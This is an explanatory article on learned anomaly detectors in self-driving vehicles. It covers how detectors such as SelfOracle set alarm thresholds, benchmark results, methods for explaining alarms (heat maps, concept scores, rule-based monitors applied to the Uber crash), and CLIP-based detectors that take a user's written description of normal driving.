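# User inspection and control of learned anomaly detectors in autonomous vehicles

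## What does a learned anomaly detector do in a self-driving vehicle?

A learned anomaly detector is a program that compares a vehicle's sensor data with examples of ordinary driving and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Self-driving vehicles need this check because they rely on deep neural networks for much of their perception and, in some designs, for steering. Engineers train these networks on recorded examples instead of writing their rules by hand. A network trained only on motorways will still output a steering angle when the camera shows a narrow city street, and the angle itself doesn't show that it is a guess. The detector runs alongside the driving network and warns when the input is too unlike ordinary driving.

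An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data used to train or test a network, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A detector's reference set is the set of examples that define what counts as normal. The manufacturer usually chooses this set before selling the vehicle, and the people who use the vehicle do not see or change it.

### From camera frame to fallback

Suppose engineers have trained and tested a car only in clear weather, and it now drives into fog. Its front camera produces about ten frames a second. A network called an encoder reduces each frame to a much shorter list of numbers, its embedding. The detector uses the embedding to calculate a single number, the anomaly score, which measures how far the frame departs from the reference set. The score stays low on the clear road and rises a little in thin mist. In thick fog it passes a fixed limit, the threshold,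 and the detector raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the fallback slows the car, stops it or asks a person to take over. The alarm alone does not change the car's path. The detector errs when it raises an alarm on a normal frame (a false alarm) or raises none on an anomalous frame (a miss).

*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a detector fits into a larger safety system. As the car drives, a monitor compares each situation with a store of situations that the developers knew or tested. If it finds no match, another component brings the vehicle to a safe state and records the data so that the developers can study the case.

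An alarm must come early enough for the driver to respond, as a current investigation in the United States shows. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Four cars had crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system engaged, and one of them had killed a pedestrian. Tesla had equipped its cars with a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility. By March 2026 the number of crashes had risen to nine. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the detection system missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

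In its follow-up letter of July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how long Tesla's system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long after that the driver receives an alert, and what the car does before it hands over control. NHTSA also notes that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. It does not describe the system as a learned anomaly detector, so the case illustrates only the task, not a particular method.

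### How SelfOracle sets its alarm

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a complete method that later researchers have used as a baseline. SelfOracle uses only the camera image, needs no access to the driving network, and is trained without any examples of crashes.

Its central part is an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the image x into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds an image x′ from that code. The code is far too short to hold every pixel, so the autoencoder can only rebuild an image well by exploiting regularities in its training images, such as where the road usually lies. After training on sunny laps it rebuilds sunny frames closely and foggy frames poorly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the two images:

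d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel.

Even on sunny laps this error varies from frame to frame, so the next step is to describe its normal spread. The researchers fit a Gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a family of curves for quantities that are always positive and occasionally large, and two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, fix the curve. An engineer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε. The threshold θ is the error that normal driving should exceed only that often:

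θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F gives the share of normal errors that fall below any value. In the researchers' example the fit yields α = 15 and β = 392, which puts the average error at about 0.038. For ε = 0.01 the threshold works out at about 0.065, and ninety-nine in a hundred normal frames should score lower.

Every number in this calculation comes from normal driving. The engineer can therefore decide how many false alarms to tolerate, but won't know how many anomalies the detector misses until someone tests it on real ones.

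Finally, SelfOracle averages the most recent errors and compares the average with the threshold, because a single odd frame, perhaps caused by a flash of reflected light, has little effect on how the car drives.

The researchers ran the test in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. They trained three driving networks to keep to the road in normal conditions, then ran 72 simulations, testing each network on each of three tracks in eight conditions. One condition matched the training data. The others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, alone or in combination, at an intensity that rose and fell during the drive. The car drove at up to 30 miles per hour. The researchers split the recordings into windows of about three seconds. They counted an alarm from SelfOracle as a success if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or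 left the road.

With ε at 5%, the best version warned of 77% of these events and raised a false alarm in 4.6% of windows on normal laps. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results table shows that the same version caught 56% with ε at 1%. DeepRoad, an earlier method that the team rebuilt for comparison, caught about a third with ε at 5%. SelfOracle still performed well when the team asked for warnings about six seconds ahead. The researchers advise caution about this result because the simulated weather was strange for most of each lap, which may partly explain the early alarms.

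The experiment used only recorded images, and no fallback took over the car. The experiment therefore measures how well an alarm predicts a crash, but not how many crashes the alarm would have prevented.

### Normal does not mean safe

In altered weather, the same version of SelfOracle, at the 5% setting, raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones. The false alarms came from windows in which rain, darkness or fog had changed the images but the car did not then crash or leave the road. Many of these alarms correctly detected a difference from the sunny driving in the reference set, but they were wrong as warnings of danger because the driving network could handle the change.

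Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a general argument about this mismatch in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a network's scope as the inputs on which it gives the right answer. An ideal safety monitor would accept every input within that scope and reject all others. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead accepts inputs that resemble the training data, which leads to two kinds of error. It rejects some new inputs that the network handles correctly, making the vehicle less useful but no safer. It also accepts some familiar-looking inputs that the network gets wrong. Across 27 test sets and two network designs, Guérin and colleagues found that very good scores at spotting OOD inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors.

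Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. This is easy for a network that names the object in a picture, since someone can label the right answer. It is harder for steering, where several angles may be acceptable for one image and a mistake shows only in what the car does next. SelfOracle's test handles this by counting crashes and departures from the road, so it measures something close to what they propose, even though the detector itself responds only to unfamiliar images.

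Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), two of whom had helped create SelfOracle, later re-tested it in the same simulator in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. In part of the test, deliberately faulty networks drove the car in ordinary sunshine, so the camera's view was normal at first. SelfOracle caught 57% of these failures on average, with 82% caught one second before the failure and 41% three seconds before. A likely explanation is that the view becomes unusual only once the car has started to leave its lane, when little room remains.

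The same study also computed the score from a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random starting point. All the copies process the same frame, and the spread of their steering angles serves as the score. In sunshine, an ensemble of ten caught 95% of the failures and raised no false alarms. Over all three parts of the test, which also included mild and severe weather, SelfOracle caught 79% of failures and 60% of its alarms were correct. For an ensemble of fifty, the figures were 94% and 96%. These results come from one simulator and one design of driving network, but they suggest that a score based on the driving network itself can reveal faults that don't show in the camera image. Such a score gives a user less to inspect, though, because it has no reference set of normal pictures like an autoencoder's.

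The line between familiar and unfamiliar is partly arbitrary. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. No single step clearly turned the photographs from familiar to unfamiliar. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further and argues that "out-of-distribution" is often a misnomer, because it is generally unclear which distribution an input should match. It proposes that whether an input counts as out-of-distribution should depend on the whole training set-up, including the data and the network's design.

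Habib and colleagues took real street scenes from a public collection, Berkeley DeepDrive, and defined riders, bicycles, motorcycles and trains as novel. Cyclists are common in most cities, and counted as anomalies here only because the researchers had left them out of the 6,239 training images. The detector they tested, GANomaly, compares the embedding of an image with that of its reconstruction. It failed, largely because it reconstructed motorcycles as faithfully as everything else. With one scoring method, it flagged 3 of the 957 images that contained a novel object. The team reached 96.3% accuracy by rescaling the scores of normal and novel images separately, but that requires knowing beforehand which images are which, and they concluded that the method had not worked.

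### What a user could see or change

What counts as normal depends on choices made in four parts of the system. An end user (the driver, passenger or operator, not an engineer) could in principle see or change each part. Inspection means seeing what the detector treats as normal or why it raised an alarm, and adjustment means changing one of the four parts.

Editing the reference set is the most direct way for a user to change what the detector treats as normal. If fog on a driver's daily route sets off an alarm every morning, adding foggy frames to the set would make that fog normal for the detector, but it would not make the car any better at driving in fog.

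Features are the properties of the input that a detector compares, and the engineers' choice of features can change what counts as abnormal in the same recordings. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) searched 100 hours of driving on European public roads for unusual six-second stretches. Their detector splits the data at random and gives higher scores to stretches that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. One feature was the change in speed. Braking from 200 to 180 km/h and braking from 30 to 10 km/h are both changes of 20 km/h, so a detector that uses the plain difference cannot tell them apart. The researchers divided the change by the highest speed, which gives 0.1 for the first case and 0.67 for the second, making the second stand out. Of the 100 stretches with the highest scores, 84 matched hazard rules that the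 team had written by hand, compared with 12 of 100 random stretches. Some of that agreement was expected because the rules used the same features as the detector.

The threshold sets how large a departure must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering it produces more alarms and fewer misses. SelfOracle derives the threshold from ε, the acceptable false-alarm rate, so a user could set it by choosing that rate, without knowing anything about reconstruction errors.

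The fallback is separate from the detector, but it is the part that people in the vehicle feel. A user might accept frequent alarms that slow the car slightly but object to the same number if each one stops it.

The value of a change depends on who makes it. The driver of a car with driver assistance remains responsible for the car and may have to take over within seconds. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no steering wheel and may not hold a licence. A remote operator monitors vehicles using what their sensors transmit. The operator of a drone or ground robot often knows the site better than the manufacturer does.

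Trust, reliance, acceptance and calibration describe different aspects of how people respond to automation, though everyday speech mixes them up. Trust is a person's expectation that the vehicle will perform well in a situation where it might not. Reliance is actually leaving the driving to the vehicle, which someone may do without trusting it if they have no other way home. Acceptance is the willingness to use automated driving, which researchers measure with a survey or by observing use. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, so a rise in trust is an improvement only where people previously trusted the system too little.

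### How well detectors work in 2026

To calibrate their trust in a detector, users need a measure of its reliability. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison, testing eight detection methods on AnoVox, a collection of synthetic road scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The version they used has 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 14.8% of the frames contain an anomalous object at a critical place on the road. They trained the methods only on normal frames. As in the other detection experiments above, no end users took part.

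The benchmark tests how well each method detects whether a frame contains an anomaly and locates the anomaly within the frame. The image-level F1 score measures detection by combining the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. To locate an anomaly, each method colours the image by how abnormal each spot appears, and the pixel-level average precision measures how well that colouring picks out the real object. A perfect score on either measure is 1. The table gives Genilotti and colleagues' results for all eight methods, using the same mid-sized encoder, DeiT-Small.

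| Method | How it represents normal | Image-level F1 | Pixel-level average precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | A probability model of normal features | 0.97 | 0.39 | 28 ms |
| PatchCore | A stored bank of normal image patches | 0.95 | 0.02 | 35 ms |
| Dinomaly | A decoder that rebuilds normal features | 0.94 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| PaDiM | Average and spread of features at each position | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1,200 ms |
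| RD4AD | A student network that decodes a teacher's features | 0.82 | 0.17 | 103 ms |
| STFPM | A student network that imitates a teacher | 0.73 | 0.42 | 35 ms |
| CFA | Stored patches, adapted to cluster tightly | 0.48 | 0.47 | 32 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | Normal features set against artificial anomalies | 0.38 | 0.01 | 32 ms |

Four of the eight methods reliably recognise an anomalous frame, but the ranking changes when they have to locate the anomaly within it. PatchCore, which is near the top at recognising anomalous frames, falls close to the bottom. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory, which stores patches of normal images without recording where in the scene they belonged. PatchCore could therefore tell a driver that something is wrong, but almost nothing about where to look. Dinomaly does well at both tasks, and a small version of it keeps the pixel-level score of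 0.66 while needing 37.6 MB of memory and 19 ms per image. The team measured these times on an ordinary Intel-based computer as a stand-in for car hardware. The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of method. PaDiM takes 24 seconds per image with the large WideResNet encoder and 45 ms with the small MobileNet.

The F1 scores are best read as upper limits, because the team computed each one at the threshold that worked best on the test frames themselves. No manufacturer can choose a threshold that way, since the anomalies a car will meet are unknown when it leaves the factory. Simulated scenes are also tidier than real streets, where GANomaly failed badly in the test by Habib and colleagues, although GANomaly is a different and older method. The anomalies in this benchmark are objects, so a driver can infer little from a good score about how the detector handles fog.

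Even within the benchmark, Dinomaly's maps have two recurring errors. On curves, they can mark the wrong part of the scene, which Genilotti and colleagues attribute to distorted perspective. They also tend to miss objects that cover very few pixels, many of which are far away, where an alarm would give a driver the most time to act.

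## How can a detector show why it raised an alarm?

An alarm means only that the anomaly score has passed the threshold. If an alarm makes a car slow down on a wet road at dusk, the driver can't tell whether the detector reacted to the rain, the failing light or a mattress in the lane. Researchers have tried to explain alarms by colouring the part of the image that raised the score, showing similar normal images, scoring the image on recognisable concepts and describing the reason in words.

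An explanation is faithful if it describes what raised the score. It can still look wrong, because the detector may have responded to something irrelevant. A user who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation will misjudge what the detector can do.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of the camera image by how much it added to the anomaly score. With an autoencoder such as SelfOracle's, each pixel adds the squared difference between its original and reconstructed values.

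Other detectors need more work. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found a way to compute comparable maps for three common types. Each type measures how far an image lies from some template of normality:

- An autoencoder uses its own reconstruction of the image as the template.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses every training image as a template, and the nearest ones count most.
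- A deep one-class detector uses one central point in the space of embeddings.

The researchers draw the map by running the calculation backwards. They divide the score among the templates that contributed to it, then each distance among the features, and finally each feature's share among the pixels.

A heat map shows where the detector found something unusual, but not what was unusual about it. A red patch over a cyclist could mean that the reference set contains no bicycles, or that the cyclist's jacket was exceptionally bright. Heat maps are also less useful when the anomaly is something missing. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, ask what a map should highlight if a detector trained on handwritten digits receives an all-black image. Traffic lights that have lost power pose the same problem. In fog, almost every pixel changes,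 so the map may colour the whole view.

### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

A detector can correctly flag an image because of the wrong features. Kauffmann and colleagues name such detectors after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from the people around him.

They trained the three types of detector on two collections of images. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur or added stripes. MVTec contains photographs of fifteen industrial products and materials, some of them defective. In both collections the researchers knew which pixels were truly anomalous, so they could check each heat map against the right answer. They then calculated:

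Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Explanation accuracy measures how closely the heat map matches the anomalous pixels, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. A high Clever Hans score means that the detector identifies anomalous images but its heat map highlights the wrong pixels.

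On MVTec, the deep one-class detector was the most accurate for 13 of the 15 products, but it also had the highest Clever Hans scores: 76.0 for toothbrushes, 75.3 for screws and 74.9 for zips. Its AUC for toothbrushes was 96.4%, so its heat maps scored only about 20 out of 100 for matching the real defects. The autoencoder's highest Clever Hans score was 69.1, for bottles, and KDE's was 62.6, for wood. These scores are each detector's worst cases, not its averages.

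In some images, the detectors responded to features other than the defect. In one photograph of a zip that had come open, the deep detector reacted mainly to the line where the fabric met the white background. In another, of a bottle seen from above with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder reacted to fine details near the rim.

Ruff and colleagues found that KDE was the best of nine detectors at finding defective wood, with an AUC of 94.7%, although it compares only raw pixels. On a board with a liquid stain, its heat map highlighted the grain instead of the stain. The researchers then changed KDE's measure of distance so that it blurred each image horizontally, which faded the vertical grain but kept the defects. The match between the heat maps and the defects rose from 0.34 to 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the AUC fell to 87%. They consider the lower AUC a more realistic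 estimate of how KDE would perform on new wood. The match improved so little that the blur can only have fixed part of the problem.

The two papers share several authors but explain the wood case differently. Ruff and colleagues attribute it to an accidental link between strong grain and defects in the test images, while Kauffmann and colleagues attribute it to the design of KDE. In images with many pixels, the distances from one image to all the others become nearly equal, so KDE in effect measures the distance to the average training image. Every board's grain differs from that average, and this difference can add more to the distance than a small hole does.

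A user who wants to correct a detector by adding examples would need to know which explanation is right. Ruff and colleagues suggest adding normal boards with strong grain, which should help if the link is accidental but may change little if the design is at fault.

The Clever Hans score has a weakness, because it counts every mismatch against the detector. When stripes covered the border of a digit, the deep detector reacted only to their edges, which lowered its explanation accuracy even though the edges were part of the anomaly. The experiments used digits and factory photographs, so they don't show how often detectors on roads find anomalies for the wrong reasons. They do show that high detection accuracy doesn't rule this out, since all three detectors found the striped digits with an AUC of 100% but produced quite different heat maps for the same digit. A detector that reliably raises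 an alarm in fog may likewise be responding to something that merely accompanies fog.

### The nearest normal examples

A detector can also show the frame that caused the alarm beside the most similar images in its reference set. This suits KDE, PatchCore and other detectors that compare new images with stored ones, since they have already calculated the distances. A driver whose car slowed in fog might see three pictures of similar roads in clear weather and conclude that the reference set contains no fog. An engineer could draw the same conclusion and record some foggy drives.

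The pictures do not show which difference raised the score. The detector may also measure similarity differently from how a person would judge it. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a white cat is closer to a dog than to other cats when a program compares the images pixel by pixel. An encoder that has learned what cats have in common would reduce this problem.

The analysis of KDE by Kauffmann and colleagues raises a further doubt about showing the nearest stored image. If all the stored images are almost equally far from the new one, the choice of the nearest is close to arbitrary. Showing it would then suggest that the alarm depended on a comparison that hardly affected the score.

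An autoencoder doesn't store training examples, but a display could show its reconstruction as a picture of what the scene should have looked like. That picture can also mislead users. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the reconstruction of a strange image may itself be unlike anything in the training data.

### Concept scores

A person would explain why an image is unusual by naming its properties. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that comes closer to this kind of explanation. The method applies to detectors that work alongside a classifier, a network that names what an image shows.

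The method splits the classifier at a middle layer. The first part divides the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A concept is a direction in the space of these lists, and a patch scores high on a concept if its list points strongly in that direction. The image's score for a concept is the highest score among its patches.

Nobody chooses the concepts by hand. In the published example, the program starts with 100 directions and adjusts them during training. A second network tries to rebuild the original lists from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector then run on the rebuilt lists. Training favours concepts that meet three conditions:

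- The classifier still names the images correctly.
- The detector gives each image nearly the same score as before.
- Accepted and flagged images have clearly different concept scores.

Choi and colleagues measure the result in two ways. Completeness is the share of the detector's ability that survives when it has only the concepts to work with:

completeness = (AUC using concepts − 0.5) / (original AUC − 0.5)

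Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUC that guessing would achieve. For example, if a detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.86, its completeness would be 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9.

Separability measures how little the concept scores of accepted and flagged images overlap. It compares the gap between the two groups' averages with the spread inside each group:

J = tr(S_w⁻¹ S_b)

Here the matrix S_b describes the gap, the matrix S_w describes the spread, and tr sums the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. A larger J means less overlap.

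The team tested the method on five existing detectors, all paired with a classifier for 50 kinds of animal. The program learned the concepts using a general photo collection as a stand-in for OOD images, and the team then tested them on other collections. The table gives the results for photographs of places. It compares concepts learned for the classifier alone, using an earlier method, with concepts learned for both the classifier and the detector.

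| Detector | Completeness, classifier's concepts | Completeness, detector's concepts | Separability, classifier's concepts | Separability, detector's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.694 | 2.756 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 | 0.444 | 1.813 |
| Generalized-ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 | 0.506 | 1.835 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.453 | 1.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.571 | 2.616 |

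The classifier's concepts explained the classifier almost perfectly, with a completeness of at least 0.977 on the equivalent measure, but they explained the detectors much less well. So knowing how a network recognises a dog isn't enough to explain why a detector accepts the picture. The separability figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact amounts, because the paper defines them as improvements over the classifier's concepts, which should make the values for those concepts zero.

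The user sees a bar chart that shows the new image's concept scores beside a normal profile. The program builds a profile for each kind of animal by averaging the concept scores of correctly accepted images. To choose which concepts to show, the program calculates how much each one adds to completeness, averaged over all combinations of the others. For collies, the two most important concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face".

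In one example, the Energy detector wrongly accepted a photograph from the places collection that the classifier had labelled as a collie. Choi and colleagues call the mistake understandable because the chart showed a normal score for dog fur and the picture did contain something furry. In another example, the classifier mistook a horse for a collie and the detector flagged the image, although the training data included horses. The horse also scored unusually on the concepts for a typical horse, such as a round brown body. The researchers suggest adding horses of other colours to the training images.

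High completeness does not guarantee a faithful explanation of each image, because AUC depends on how the detector ranks a whole collection. Two sets of scores could have the same AUC but disagree about individual images. Choi and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising differences on each image during training.

Choi and colleagues ran no user study, so they have not shown that the charts help people. They explain that such a study would be difficult. People have some idea of what makes a dog a collie, but to judge a detector they need a sense of the whole range of normal images, which a few examples can hardly provide. Using the method in a car would also require road images, a collection of unusual scenes and a suitable network to split. The method would not apply directly to SelfOracle, because SelfOracle works without access to the driving network.

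### Reasons from rules: the Uber crash

A detector that uses written rules can give reasons that people can read directly. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a system that places a monitor on each subsystem of a car. Each monitor receives a short description of what its subsystem has reported and checks it against rules.

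If the camera system reports a mailbox crossing the street, the monitor looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and finds that it is an object. One of the monitor's rules is that objects cannot move by themselves, so it labels the report unreasonable and shows that rule as the reason. If the report also mentions a hurricane, the monitor accepts the report. For driving decisions, Gilpin used rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A program extracted 221 candidate rules, which she reduced to 90.

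These monitors rely on rules instead of a reference set, so they are not learned anomaly detectors in the usual sense. Their explanations are faithful because the rule that triggers the alarm is also the explanation. However, the rule doesn't show why the vision network produced a strange label.

When the monitors disagree, a component called the synthesizer decides which subsystem to trust. It follows a list of priorities. Passenger safety is at the top, and it is the only priority Gilpin implemented. Her safety rule requires the car to keep a steady speed and direction, with no threat present. A threat is any large, moving object near the car.

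Gilpin tried the system on a reconstruction of a fatal crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the scene in the CARLA simulator and analysed the recorded data afterwards. CARLA couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so she altered the data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. She also set the camera system's labels by hand to switch between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, as the investigators' preliminary report had described. The three monitors reached these conclusions:

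- The camera system's labels contradicted each other, so the car should give them less weight.
- The lidar had found a large moving object, which the car should avoid.
- The braking, steering and power systems showed fast, steady driving, so the car could proceed.

The synthesizer found that the object detected by the lidar met the definition of a threat, so it gave the lidar data priority over the camera data and output a recommendation to veer and slow down. Gilpin did not test whether this manoeuvre would have prevented the crash.

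The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a more complicated failure. The real car combined data from its cameras, lidar and radar to classify an object, so it had no separate camera and lidar classifications to reconcile. Whenever it changed an object's label, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting where the object would go next. It assumed that objects labeled "other" were stationary, and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in its path. It was also designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency.

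Gilpin's monitors could report that the pedestrian's label kept changing. None of them covered the prediction of her path, which discarded evidence of her movement each time the label changed. Such an explanation can reveal faults only in the parts of the car that someone has chosen to monitor.

Gilpin also tested the system on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. She gave about half the objects in each frame a wrong label or a slightly wrong size, then checked whether the system detected the errors. In one case, a pedestrian was labeled "traffic cone", and the system explained that the object was too tall. Without the synthesizer, the system judged 85.6% of objects correctly. Always trusting one chosen subsystem raised this to 88.9%, and using the safety priority raised it to 93.5%. The safety priority also cut missed errors from 7.3% to 1.7%. Real faults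 may be harder to find than these artificial ones, particularly if several sensors fail in the same way.

### Sentences from a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a road scene without hand-written rules. Whether its description explains an alarm depends on how engineers connect the model to the detector.

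In one arrangement, a separate detector raises the alarm and the model then describes the frame. The description is calculated separately from the anomaly score and may have nothing to do with it. With the stained board, the model would probably mention the stain, because that is what most people would notice. The user would then conclude that the detector recognises stains, although the heat map showed that the detector was responding to the grain.

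A single model can both classify a scene as abnormal and generate the reason, but that reason may not describe what led to the classification. Engineers can test this by changing the image. If the explanation cites a mattress in the lane, they can remove the mattress and see whether the model still classifies the scene as abnormal. They can also change something the explanation did not mention, such as the light. If the classification then changes, the explanation was incomplete.

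Asking people whether an explanation sounds convincing does not test whether it is faithful. Gilpin asked 100 online workers to rate 40 of her monitors' explanations from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.94. In a separate test, the monitors misjudged 18 of 100 descriptions. One monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because "a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own". ConceptNet listed hamburgers as food and food as an animal, and the monitor combined the two entries. The explanation faithfully reflected this reasoning, and its absurdity made the error easy to spot. A fluent language model might give a plausible reason for the same wrong verdict, which would make the error harder to find.

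Gilpin, citing earlier work, warns that judging explanations by human ratings can favor persuasive systems over transparent ones. She considers it unethical to simplify an explanation in order to increase trust, and proposes letting users ask for more detail.

### What a person can use in seconds

A person in the car may have only seconds to read an explanation. In the Uber crash, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before, according to Smart Cities Dive, a news site that summarised the NTSB's findings. The synthesizer's explanation of Gilpin's reconstruction is 42 words long, which would take a safety driver about ten seconds to read at about four words a second. Gilpin intended her explanations mainly for the car's own systems and for engineers, who don't face this time limit.

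A driver who may have to take over needs to know where the problem is and what the car is about to do. A coloured outline and a few words, such as "object crossing, braking", could convey both. This helps only if the detector can locate the anomaly, which PatchCore mostly failed to do. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take over, so a brief reason for the braking may be enough.

Engineers reviewing recorded alarms have time to compare many heat maps, remove objects from images and repeat the test after each change. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that even specialists cannot inspect the explanation of every new prediction, so they also need to understand which faults a type of detector is prone to.

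A driver who looks at an alarm after parking has minutes instead of seconds to study it. A heat map could show which part of the scene raised the score, and the nearest normal frames could show what the reference set lacks. Those frames are also what the driver would change to keep the alarm from recurring.

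## Can a user describe normal driving in words?

Picking frames out of a stored collection takes time, and many drivers would find it easier to type or speak a sentence describing normal driving. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that accepts such a description. In the paper's example, the driver tells the car to expect a clear, bright and open road, and the detector should treat everything else as out-of-distribution. The researchers, all at the University of Florida, presented the method at a workshop on trust in robots.

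### A shared space for images and sentences

The method compares a sentence with a picture using CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which consists of two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Training compares every image in a batch with every text in the batch, then adjusts the image and text encoders so that matching pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less similar. In an example from *Generative Models* (2026), a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" end up with nearly the same embedding. Because the text encoder accepts any sentence, CLIP can compare a road scene with a description that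 no engineer thought of beforehand.

The measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and compares the directions of the two arrows:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Here q is the embedding of the image and k is that of the sentence. The product q · k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. With CLIP, even a sentence that fits an image well usually scores far below 1, so only differences between scores are informative.

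### From sentences to an alarm

Mao and colleagues build the detector from recorded normal images and a set of sentences:

1. Shuffle the normal images and split them into two groups.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each image in the first group and each sentence. Each image now has a short list of numbers, one per sentence, and this list serves as its new embedding.
3. Average the lists to obtain a typical normal list.
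4. Calculate the same kind of list for each image in the second group and measure its distance from the average.
5. Fit a Gamma distribution to these distances, as SelfOracle does with reconstruction errors, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal images, such as 90%, falls below it.

The detector raises an alarm if a new frame's list is farther from the average than the threshold. In some versions, the researchers add or append the list to an embedding from an ordinary image encoder.

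The researchers use cosine similarity again as the distance in step 4. This is confusing because similarity is high when two lists are alike, while a distance should be low. The paper first places anomalies below the threshold and later places them above it. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a proper distance and removes the contradiction.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. A driver writes two sentences, and the reference set contains two frames of clear road. The camera then captures a third frame in fog.

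| Frame | Similarity to "a clear, bright, open road" | Similarity to "a road in thick fog" | Distance from the normal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, recorded as normal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0008 |
| Another clear road, recorded as normal | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.0008 |
| New frame in fog | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.048 |

The average of the two normal lists is (0.29, 0.21). For the foggy frame, the distance is:

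1 − (0.29 × 0.22 + 0.21 × 0.30) / (0.358 × 0.372) = 0.048

The foggy frame is about sixty times as far from the average as either clear frame, so almost any sensible threshold would separate it from them. A real detector would need many more images, including a separate set of them to choose the threshold.

### What the sentences control

Of the four parts that a user could change, the driver's sentences set the features that the detector measures but don't change the reference set. The recorded images in that set still determine which values are normal. If the manufacturer had recorded them in fog, the normal average would lie near (0.22, 0.30), and the same two sentences would produce an alarm on a clear road.

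A written description can have the opposite effect from the one the driver wants. Someone who commutes through fog might write "a foggy road is normal" to stop the morning alarms. The detector would then score how closely each frame resembles a foggy road. Foggy frames would score differently from the clear ones in the reference set, so the alarms could become more frequent. To make fog normal, somebody would have to add foggy frames to the reference set.

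A single sentence isn't enough either, at least with the distance that Mao and colleagues chose. It gives each image only one number, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers while ignoring their size. Two positive single numbers always have the same direction, so every image would be at distance 0 from the average. The driver would therefore have to split the request for a clear, bright and open road into several sentences, or the detector would need another measure of distance. Even with several sentences, a frame that matched each of them half as well as a normal frame would count as perfectly normal.

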